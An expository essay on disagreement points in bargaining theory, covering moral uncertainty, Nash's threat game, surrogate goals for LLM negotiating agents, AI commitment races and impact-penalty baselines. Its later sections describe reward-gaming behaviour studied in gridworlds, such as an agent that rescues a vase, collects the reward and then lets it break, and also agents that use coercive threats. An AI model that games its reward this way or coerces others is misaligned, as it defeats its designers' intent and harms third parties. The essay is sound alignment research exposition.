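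This is stronger evidence for the prediction than for the reasoning behind it. People who simply like equal splits would also divide 50/50 until one of them could do better elsewhere. In Anbarci and Feltovich's demand game, subjects got the fallback automatically when their demands were incompatible, so nobody had to decide to leave and the floor argument didn't apply. Subjects still responded to it only half as much as Nash's rule predicts. The 1989 result may therefore partly reflect a taste for equality, as well as any understanding that a threat to leave was empty.

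### Bargains that cannot break down

In all these cases, facts about the negotiation determine which fallback counts, but some bargains are imaginary. A person might think it 75 per cent likely that only people matter morally and 25 per cent likely that ecosystems matter for their own sake. These percentages are the person's credences in the two moral theories. One way to choose is to average the values the theories give each option, weighted by credence, and pick the option with the highest average. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it requires a common scale for comparing the theories' values.

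Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, let the theories bargain instead. Each theory acts as a bargainer whose utility is the value it gives to an option, and the chosen option maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the person's credences. Rescaling one theory's values doesn't change the choice, so the theories need no common scale. But they do need a disagreement point, and no facts settle what two theories would do if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss these candidates:

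- **Each theory's worst outcome.** The fallback combines the lowest value that each theory gives to any available option, even if no single option is the worst for both. A variant considers only options on the Pareto frontier.
- **A random dictator.** A lottery selects one theory, with probability equal to the person's credence in it, and that theory's favourite option goes ahead.
- **A fallback from outside the set of options.** This might be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

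Suppose the person with these credences has to respond to a flood. One plan saves every house in a valley but destroys a wetland. The other saves the wetland but lets some houses flood, though nobody dies. The first plan scores 1 on the people-only theory and 0 on the ecosystem theory, and the second scores 0 and 1. If the person does nothing, the flood drowns several people and destroys the wetland, which scores −3 on the people-only theory and 0 on the ecosystem theory.

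The person may also choose between the plans by lottery. The Nash rule then gives the houses plan a probability of

q = d₁ + p₁(1 − d₁ − d₂)

which is the weighted split formula for dividing money, with probability in place of money. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the rule selects one plan for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove an equivalent result for any choice between two options on which the theories disagree.

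| Fallback | Value to people-only theory | Value to ecosystem theory | Probability of saving the houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst plan | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Random dictator | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Doing nothing | −3 | 0 | 0% |
| Doing nothing, after an evacuation | −1 | 0 | 50% |

If doing nothing is the fallback, the person saves the wetland for certain, despite having only 25 per cent credence in the theory that favours this. Doing nothing is so bad under the people-only theory that the bargain settles on the plan that is best under the other theory. Evacuating the valley beforehand makes doing nothing less terrible and raises the chance of saving the houses to one half. So the more lives are at stake if the person does nothing, the less influence the people-only theory has.

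A theory with 1 per cent credence can win in the same way, but only with a fallback that is extremely bad for the rival theory. In the flood example, doing nothing is no worse for the ecosystem theory than the houses plan. If the ecosystem theory had only 1 per cent credence, the person would be certain to save the wetland only if the people-only theory valued doing nothing at −99 or less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the general condition for such a result.

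The worst-outcome and random-dictator fallbacks agree when there are only two options, but they can give different results when there is also a good compromise, even though the table might suggest they are interchangeable. In one of the paper's examples, each theory assigns 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's, and both assign 0.7 to a third option. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, the Nash rule selects this compromise whenever both credences are at least 0.3. If the credences are 0.8 and 0.2, it gives the stronger theory's favourite a one-third chance and the compromise the rest. With the random-dictator fallback and the same credences, the favourite's chance rises to 64 per cent.

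Even the worst outcome needs a precise definition, because it depends on which options are available. In another example from the paper, Abdullah has to choose between grant applications and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-species value | Humans-only value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
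| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Random chemical tests on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal. Without the rat study, the worst values are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins, with gains of 5 and 9. Adding the rat study lowers the worst value for the all-species theory to −50. The gains are then 60 and 10 for the cash and 65 and 9 for the disease project, so the cash wins because its product is 600 and the disease project's is 585. An application that nobody would fund has changed which of the others gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to take the worst values from only the options on the Pareto frontier, rather than from all options.

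### Does the fallback build in the answer?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they are looking for a disagreement point that gives a satisfactory theory of moral uncertainty. One objection is that the fallback then produces the verdict, rather than the bargaining. In the flood example, someone who wants to give the houses plan a 40 per cent chance can set the fallback at (0.4, 0.6). That point is already on the frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over and the rule returns 40 per cent. The same method works for any other percentage. If we choose the fallback because we like its verdicts, those verdicts aren't evidence for the bargaining theory.

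General requirements can narrow the choice, as the rat study shows, but they still leave more than one candidate. Some versions of the rival approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, require a similar choice. They create a common scale by adjusting each theory's values to have the same spread across a set of options, and somebody has to decide which options belong in the set. Including the rat study there would also change each theory's weight. The objection therefore weakens any claim that bargaining avoids arbitrary comparisons between theories, but it doesn't show that the rival approach is better.

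In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the rival approach, for two other reasons. One concerns donors who want to divide their money between poverty relief and animal welfare. The Nash rule can recommend this, but if the value under each theory rises in proportion to the money spent, the rule ranks the split no higher than a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that such donors would be content with the coin toss.

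Their other reason is that the verdict depends on how many decisions the person considers at once. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If she treats the choices separately, the rule recommends a coin toss for each, with an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters more to it. That means letting the two die and donating to reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both theories.

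The published version of the paper is less negative about bargaining. It says that bargaining is not obviously superior to the alternative, but "neither is it clearly inferior". *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) quotes this passage, then defends a bargaining theory with a different fallback.

Their model treats theories as agents in a market. Each theory starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and may spend that share as it likes. Two theories sign a contract only if both prefer it to spending separately. Someone torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens divides the money in proportion to their credences, because neither theory has anything to offer the other.

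The model departs from proportional shares when they would be wasteful. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which more births are good and a theory on which they are bad. If she spends half her money as each theory recommends, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that, on both theories, this outcome has a value of 0 and spending everything on malaria nets has a value of 3. The Nash rule recommends the nets when the split spending is the disagreement point.

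Some choices involve nothing that the theories can divide. For these, each theory gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding that is again equal to the credence in it. This is the same as the random dictator, except that the theories can trade before the draw. In the flood example, the lottery gives the houses plan a 75 per cent chance, however many people would drown if the person did nothing.

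The lottery is harder to accept when one of the outcomes is a killing. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent credence that this is forbidden. No trade between the two theories is possible, so the model gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever option would be most likely to win the lottery, which here means not pushing the man.

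One reply to the problem of Jenny's two decisions is that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should treat them as one choice. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the principle doesn't require her to consider every future choice. This reply doesn't specify exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

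The market gives its fallback a rationale that doing nothing and the worst outcomes lack, since people who trade start from what they own. But moral theories have no holdings until someone assigns them shares, and Kaczmarek and colleagues say openly that their shares build in proportional giving as the default. A reader who already finds proportional giving attractive gets a theory of when to depart from it. Someone who would rather give everything to the charity with the highest expected value has no reason to accept the initial shares, and the later bargaining can't justify them.

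## Threats: when bargainers choose the fallback

In the cases so far, the bargainers took the fallback as given. But what happens after talks fail usually depends on what the parties do to each other. A union can strike or keep working, and a firm can lock its workers out or keep the factory open. Each side therefore has some control over the fallback and can use that control to seek a better deal.

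### Nash's threat game

Nash's 1950 model left threats out. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to include them. Each person first commits to a threat, the action they will take if the talks fail. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point d. The two then bargain, knowing in advance that they will reach the Nash solution measured from d. Because they always agree in the model, they never carry out their threats. The commitment matters because a person whose threat didn't secure an agreement might otherwise prefer to back down.

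Suppose utility is money and the two can pay each other. Let M be the largest total they can earn together. The formula for splitting 100 then becomes

x₁ = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2

The threats don't change M, so the first person wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and the second wants it to be as small as possible. Suppose that carrying out some threat would cost the first person c and the second person h. Making the threat changes the first person's share by

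(h − c)/2

This is positive whenever the action would hurt the second person more than the first, so someone who cares only about their own money has a reason to look for such actions, including ones they would never otherwise consider.

Choosing the threats is a zero-sum game, meaning that one person's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, v. The first person can make sure that d₁ − d₂ is at least v on average, and the second can make sure that it is no more than v. The first person's final payoff is then

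½ max(u₁ + u₂) + ½ v

and the second person's is the same with a minus sign before the last term. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They point out that Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had proposed different solutions to games with threats, and that all of them reduce to this one when people can make payments.

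In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First at airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **First at beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The highest total is 240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach. In the game over the difference, each seller's best threat is to go to the beach, which gives v = 50 − 100 = −50. The CoCo value is therefore 95 for the first seller and 145 for the second. The first goes to the airport, earns 40 and receives 55 from the second.

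This threat is mild, because each seller would go to the beach anyway if there were no deal. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) considers someone who gains a power that is good only for hurting people. Suppose Alice and Bob have no business with each other, so both get 0 with or without a deal. Alice then acquires a device that would cost Bob $1,000 and that she can use for free. The best total is still 0, which they get if she doesn't use the device. But v is now 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000, so the CoCo value is 500 for Alice and −500 for Bob, which means Bob pays Alice $500 not to use it. If using the device would cost Alice $200, she would still get $400.

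Alice and Bob would each pay up to $500 for such a device. Suppose each can buy one for $300. If only Alice buys, she gains $200. If only Bob buys, Alice loses $500. If both buy, the threats cancel out and each loses $300. Each does better by buying, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that the devices did not exist.

### The axiom behind the $500

Kalai and Kalai prove that, when both people know all the payoffs, the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a set of five axioms. Diffractor attributes the $500 payment to one of these, monotonicity in actions, which requires that an extra option never lowers its holder's payoff. In a shorter article, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom from an arbitrator's point of view. An arbitrator wants the parties to reveal all their options, because that may raise the total payoff,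 and so shouldn't punish them for doing it.

Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If Alice's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of her own, a sensible Bob swerves and Alice gets 4. If someone fits a steering wheel, the two are in the same position and Bob can reasonably ask for 3 each, which leaves Alice with 1 less than she got when she couldn't swerve.

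The CoCo value gives Alice 3 with the wheel and only 2.5 without it, so it satisfies the axiom. The lower figure comes from allowing Bob to threaten to crash into a car that can't swerve. If the talks failed, Bob would be foolish to carry out the threat, since he would get 0 instead of 1.

According to Diffractor, it is a mistake to treat someone who chooses to do harm like someone who can't avoid it. You might pay a person who was forced by bad luck to hurt you, but you needn't pay them if they had other options. Monotonicity in actions, however, requires that a threatener with other options get at least as much as one without.

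### A fallback that each side would really play

Diffractor proposes using only fallbacks that are equilibria, meaning that each side's action is its best reply to the other's if the talks fail. The two then maximise their total and split the surplus equally, as before. If using the device costs Alice even one dollar, her best reply after a failure is not to use it, so the fallback is (0, 0) and Bob pays nothing.

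The repair works less well in the original case, where the device is free to use. Alice is then indifferent between using it and not using it if bargaining fails, so both choices are equilibria. Bob pays $500 or nothing, depending on which one is the fallback.

Chicken has the same problem in a more serious form. In one equilibrium, Alice drives straight and Bob swerves, for payoffs of (4, 1), and in the other the roles and payoffs are reversed. The best total is 6, so using the first equilibrium as the fallback gives Alice 4.5 and Bob 1.5, while using the second gives Alice 1.5 and Bob 4.5. Choosing which equilibrium to use is as hard as the bargaining problem the fallback was meant to solve.

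Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can act on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. If the light picks one driver at random to go straight, neither gains by disobeying. The fallback is then (2.5, 2.5), and the final split is 3 each. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than ordinary ones, and any mixture of them is another correlated equilibrium. But a light that sends Alice straight 90 per cent of the time is an equilibrium too. Diffractor has no principled way to call it unfair, and presents the whole proposal as an open problem.

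People can also change what counts as a best reply. If Alice negotiates through an AI agent, she could train the agent to enjoy using the device. Using it would then be the agent's best reply, and the $500 threat would return as an equilibrium fallback. A commenter on Diffractor's post made the general point that agents gain by reshaping their preferences before they bargain. The commenter didn't think this was decisive, because the CoCo scheme doesn't ensure that agents report their preferences honestly either.

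Evidence suggests that changing an agent's attitudes can greatly change how bargainers split the surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining between language-model agents. An owner can, without giving anything up, prompt an agent to act more patiently than the owner really is. This prompted patience explained more of the variation in the split than anything else the study examined.

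The same commenter questioned the idea that only equilibrium threats should be taken seriously. Under updateless decision theory, an agent picks the policy with the best results overall and keeps to it, even when a single step looks harmful to it. One such policy for Alice is to drive straight whenever bargaining breaks down. If Bob gives in because of this policy, bargaining doesn't break down and the crash never happens. Choosing the threat was then Alice's best choice, although carrying it out would not be a best reply.

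But Bob can also choose a whole policy, including one of never giving in to threats. If both keep to their policies, they crash. The freedom to commit makes extreme threats possible, but it doesn't show that anyone should use them as the baseline for bargaining.

The commenter then suggested using whatever happens when talks fail as the baseline. This would at least ensure that both sides prefer the agreement to the likely alternative. It is hard to apply because nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided, so the estimate would have to come from negotiations that did fail.

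### Two fallbacks in one game

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) compares the two kinds of fallback in a setting where agents cannot threaten each other directly. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain distant civilisations that reason much as we do but want different things. We can't communicate with them or affect them, but if we decide to promote some of what they value, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding to promote some of what we value. Treutlein treats the choice of a compromise among these agents as a bargaining problem, which requires a disagreement point even though the agents never negotiate.

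One of Treutlein's examples has two players. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second plays a₁ | Second plays a₂ | Second plays a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays b₁** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **First plays b₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The first player does better with b₂ whatever the second does, and the second does best with a₂ whatever the first does. The only equilibrium therefore gives payoffs of (3, 3). With that as the fallback, the Nash product is largest at (4, 4), where both players gain 1.

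In the threat game, the second player commits to a₃ instead. Compared with the equilibrium, this would cost the second player 1 and the first player 6. The first player can't improve on b₂, so the disagreement point is (−3, 2), and the Nash rule maximises

(u₁ + 3)(u₂ − 2)

The players can't pay each other, but they can use lotteries. The largest product is at (2.5, 4.75), which they reach by choosing (2, 5) with probability 3/4 and (4, 4) with probability 1/4.

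| Fallback | Disagreement point | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Threat game | (−3, 2) | (2.5, 4.75) |

With the threat fallback, the first player ends up with less than the 3 they would get if both players pursued their own interests. The second player gains 0.75 from having a₃ available, even though they never play it.

Treutlein gives two reasons to doubt the threat fallback. It requires players to commit to acting against their own interests if bargaining fails, which people often can't do credibly. It may also lead to agreements based on coercion, which Treutlein thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse, though telling coercion from fair trade itself requires some default outcome. Both reasons seem stronger for agents who never communicate. In the threat fallback's favour, Nash derived it from axioms as well as from a game, and one of the axioms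 is again that losing options never helps a player. Treutlein also proves that the threat-based compromise can be stable, meaning that each player's action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions, so this kind of stability can't rule it out.

The equilibrium fallback also has a problem with three or more players. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get (5, 5, 15) if each pursues their own values. An agreement worth (6, 6, 17) would be better for everyone. But the first two players share a goal, and if they cooperate on it and ignore the third, the payoffs are (8, 8, 5), so they have no reason to accept 6 each. No feasible agreement gives them 8 each and the third player 15, so every agreement that gives each player at least their equilibrium payoff also gives someone a reason to leave.

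Treutlein suggests a lower fallback, which is the most a player could get if the others cooperated among themselves in the way worst for that player, but without making threats. In this example the fallback is 5 for each player. This allows the stable outcome (8, 8, 5) but doesn't guarantee it, because the Nash rule with equal weights selects (7, 7, 11), and the first two players would still gain by leaving.

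Diffractor ran into a related problem in games with more than two players. Each player's share depends on what every possible coalition could earn, which depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight among themselves or act alone. The threat-based value settles this by having each coalition play a zero-sum game against everyone else. *Cooperative strategic games* gives axioms and a simple formula for that value with any number of players. Diffractor's proposal has no comparable extension for fallbacks based on equilibria.

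### Making threats harmless

Surrogate goals are a way to reduce the damage from threats without deciding which fallback is right. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

Suppose Bob runs a business and an AI agent makes some of his decisions. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob could prepare for such threats by making his agent want to prevent Alice from burning $100 just as much as it wants to prevent the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

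If the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and the agent refuses three threats in ten, the switch saves him $300 per threat on average. Alice's chance of success is unchanged. The agent still bargains from the old disagreement point, in which failure is costly, but failure now does Bob much less actual harm.

The scheme depends on Alice believing that the agent really cares about burnt money. She also needs a reason to switch to threatening the surrogate, because she will be indifferent if both threats are equally effective and take the same resources. Bob can give her one by making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. The two goals should also be unrelated. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, someone who already fears death adopts "prevent murder" as a surrogate, and a single death threat then targets both goals. Even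 if the goals are unrelated, a threatener might threaten both at once to increase the pressure.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates the idea with two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to accept the other's view of a fair division, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

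### Surrogate goals in language-model agents

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow such a scheme. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with the help of GPT-4. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse.

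The experiment compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught a model to answer money-burning threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked a model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
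- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The three-step procedure uses separate conversations so that the responding model is given only an ordinary threat. A model told that the threat is only to burn money may refuse more often, because its user would come to no harm.

The main measure was the squared difference between the model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change and its original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat. The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses per scenario. They also built 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, to check that the model hadn't just started protecting money from fire whatever the cause.

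| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Typical change when money may burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The last column shows changes in the probability of acting to save the money. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. Both this procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on performance in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on them, mainly because the model refused more questions.

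These results concern older models, including GPT-3.5, which refused so often during translation that the three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones almost as readily as to real ones. More importantly, the experiment tested only the target. It showed that an agent can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but no threatener had to decide whether to believe this and switch. Real targets also have more than two responses. Bob could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, for example, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be.

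### Early commitments between AI systems

AI systems may be able to make commitments that people can't, for instance by handing a negotiation to a successor whose instructions the other side can inspect. This could make surrogate goals credible, but also threats and demands. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because checking the other side's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

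One remedy is for a system to demand 60 per cent unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment, but announcing this policy gives its opponent a reason to make a high demand and wait for the system to yield. Each side may therefore conclude that the unconditional commitment is safer.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) separates the bargaining from an earlier phase in which the agents decide how they will bargain. In that phase they can commit to part of a strategy, spend time thinking, or open and close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. An agent might close a channel so that its opponent gains nothing by committing first, but this is risky because the opponent may do the same. Nash's threat game assumes that both sides choose their threats in equilibrium. DiGiovanni drops this assumption, so the agents can misjudge each other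 and end up in a conflict neither expected.

Early commitments can also rule out later repairs. The Center's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war left nobody to give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The order of commitments may also matter. If an agent sets its demands knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb any threats, it has less reason to keep them moderate, much as an insured driver has less reason to be careful. Other agents that foresee this may refuse to cooperate with the scheme. The agenda therefore lists whether surrogate goals have to come before any other bargaining commitments as an important question.

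Agents that have already made incompatible demands may still limit their losses. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that can read each other's code before they act. In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth (3, 1) to their owners, the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), and there is no meeting unless they choose the same slot. If each insists on its owner's favourite, both owners get 0. A renegotiation program still makes the same demand, but if the demands clash and the other program will also renegotiate, both switch to the third slot.

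They prove that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent expects to do no worse by being willing to renegotiate this far. It is then guaranteed at least its lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier, which here is 1. Renegotiation can't guarantee more, because an agent may hold out for its favourite outcome. The main assumption is that others won't bargain harder against an agent because it is willing to renegotiate. The Center's 2026 agenda says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking on this point because it offers the guaranteed minimum unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

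The same minimum can also serve as a disagreement point. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Diffractor later developed a bargaining solution that uses it this way, following a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Treutlein's two-player game, each player's lowest payoff on the frontier is 2, and the Nash rule measured from (2, 2) selects (4, 4) whether or not the second player has a₃. But the players would not get (2, 2) if they failed to agree, so a second player who could commit to a₃ might refuse to bargain from that point.

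## Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction in impact penalties

Bargainers can use threats to move the disagreement point. An agent with an impact penalty usually has no such control over its baseline, because its designer fixed the rule that sets it. But the agent can change how far the world is from the baseline, and the easiest way to do that may be something nobody wanted. Much of the evidence about this comes from a few papers first released between 2017 and 2019, which tested simple agents in tiny simulated worlds.

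### Why designers penalise side effects

In the earlier examples, a well-chosen penalty protected the vase but still allowed making the omelette. A designer could instead write separate rules for the vase, the carpet and the cat, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of human work and is unlikely to scale to complex environments. A ban on all irreversible acts would be shorter, but it would also forbid making the omelette.

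At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ in state sₜ and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ·d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

The designer chooses the baseline state s′, the deviation measure d and the strength λ separately, so experimenters can change one at a time to find out which causes a failure.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early impact penalty for AI systems that might become extremely powerful. Such a system could, for example, filter spam by shutting down the internet. Its objective is u − μR, where u rewards the task, R penalises impact and μ sets the strength of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that success at the task could never outweigh unlimited disruption.

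"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. The start signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, which gives that world some probability. The AI compares what it expects if the signal arrives with what it expects if it doesn't. One version of the impact penalty, R, makes this comparison across millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

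This baseline depends on what other people would do. If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the baseline world might soon contain an AI anyway. People might also behave differently because they knew the AI was running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody can tell whether it is on except through the effects of its decisions.

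### Three baseline states

Later researchers usually define inaction as a "no-op", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and let Iᵗ(s) be the state after t such steps. If the environment is random, I(s) and Iᵗ(s) are probability distributions over states.

| Baseline | Baseline state at time t | What the penalty compares with the present |
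|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = Iᵗ(s₀) | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues then adopted a variant of it in a revision of their own paper.

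The following example shows how the three baselines differ over time. Suppose a bowl holds ten apples and a family eats one every hour. A robot throws away three apples in the first hour and then does nothing. The deviation measure is the difference in the number of apples.

| Hour | Apples left | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 (difference 4) | 9 (difference 3) | 9 (difference 3) |
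| 2 | 5 | 10 (difference 5) | 8 (difference 3) | 5 (difference 0) |
| 3 | 4 | 10 (difference 6) | 7 (difference 3) | 4 (difference 0) |
| Total | | 15 | 9 | 3 |

The starting-state baseline penalises the robot for the apples the family ate as well as the three the robot threw away. The inaction baseline leaves out the family's apples but penalises the robot every hour for the same three. The stepwise inaction baseline penalises the robot only once, in the hour when it threw them away, because by the second hour those apples are also missing from the baseline.

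### The sushi belt and interference

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid to represent a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. One route to the goal avoids the dish. Another route of the same length goes through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt, so the person doesn't eat it.

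Suppose the walk takes six steps and the person would eat the dish at step 4. Suppose also that the measure adds a penalty of 1 at every step where the dish has been eaten in only one of the two states.

| Baseline | Total charge for leaving the dish | Total charge for taking it off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 3 |

The dish is uneaten in the starting state. If the agent leaves it alone, the person eats it at step 4 and the agent receives a penalty of 1 at each of steps 4, 5 and 6. If the agent takes it off the belt, the dish stays uneaten and there is no penalty. The agent scores 50 for taking the dish and 50 − 3λ for letting the person eat it, so it prefers to take the dish, which is interference, at any positive λ. If a designer saw the hungry person and made the penalty stronger, the agent would have more reason to interfere.

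With the inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the comparison world, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it alone. The stepwise baseline gives no penalty either, because skipping the agent's last action wouldn't have changed what happened to the dish.

### The vase belt and offsetting

In the second environment, the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to save the vase and then leave it alone.

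Suppose the vase would break at step 5 if left on the belt, and the agent takes it off at step 2. The agent can then leave it off, or put it back at step 4, in which case it breaks at step 7. The measure assigns a penalty of 1 at every step where the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other.

| Baseline | Total charge for leaving the vase off | Total charge for putting it back |
|---|---|---|
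| Starting state | 0 | 14 |
| Inaction | 16 | 2 |

If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken at step 5. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that saves the vase is therefore penalised 1 at every step from 5 to 20. If it later puts the vase back, it is penalised only at steps 5 and 6, because after that the vase is broken in both the actual and the baseline outcome. With λ = 1, the agent scores 34 if it keeps the vase safe and 48 if it saves the vase, collects the reward and then lets the vase break. With λ = 3, the scores are 2 and 44.

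This is called offsetting. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for rescuing items that people have thrown out by mistake. It might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away again.

The stepwise baseline removes the motive to put the vase back on the belt because it penalises the rescue only once, when it happens. After that, the comparison is with the agent doing nothing while the vase is already safe, so putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty. To penalise the agent for the breakage, the comparison also has to include later outcomes, because the vase is still whole when it returns to the belt.

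Turner and colleagues describe the assumption behind each baseline. For the starting state, it is that the world begins in a good arrangement. For inaction, it is that existing processes will produce a good arrangement without the agent. For stepwise inaction, it is that people and other processes will keep adjusting things in response to what the agent does.

### Failures that come from the deviation measure

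The sushi and vase calculations used a measure invented for the purpose. A general measure has to work without a list of things that matter. Krakovna and colleagues compared three, two of which depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, R is 0. With γ = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.951. With γ = 1, called the undiscounted case, every state is either reachable or not, and the number of steps makes no difference.

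- **Unreachability** is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state from the present one.
- **Relative reachability** is the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0). It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach states in general.
- **Attainable utility** uses a set of reward functions. For each one, it takes the most the agent could earn from the baseline state and the most it could earn from the present state, and then averages the absolute differences.

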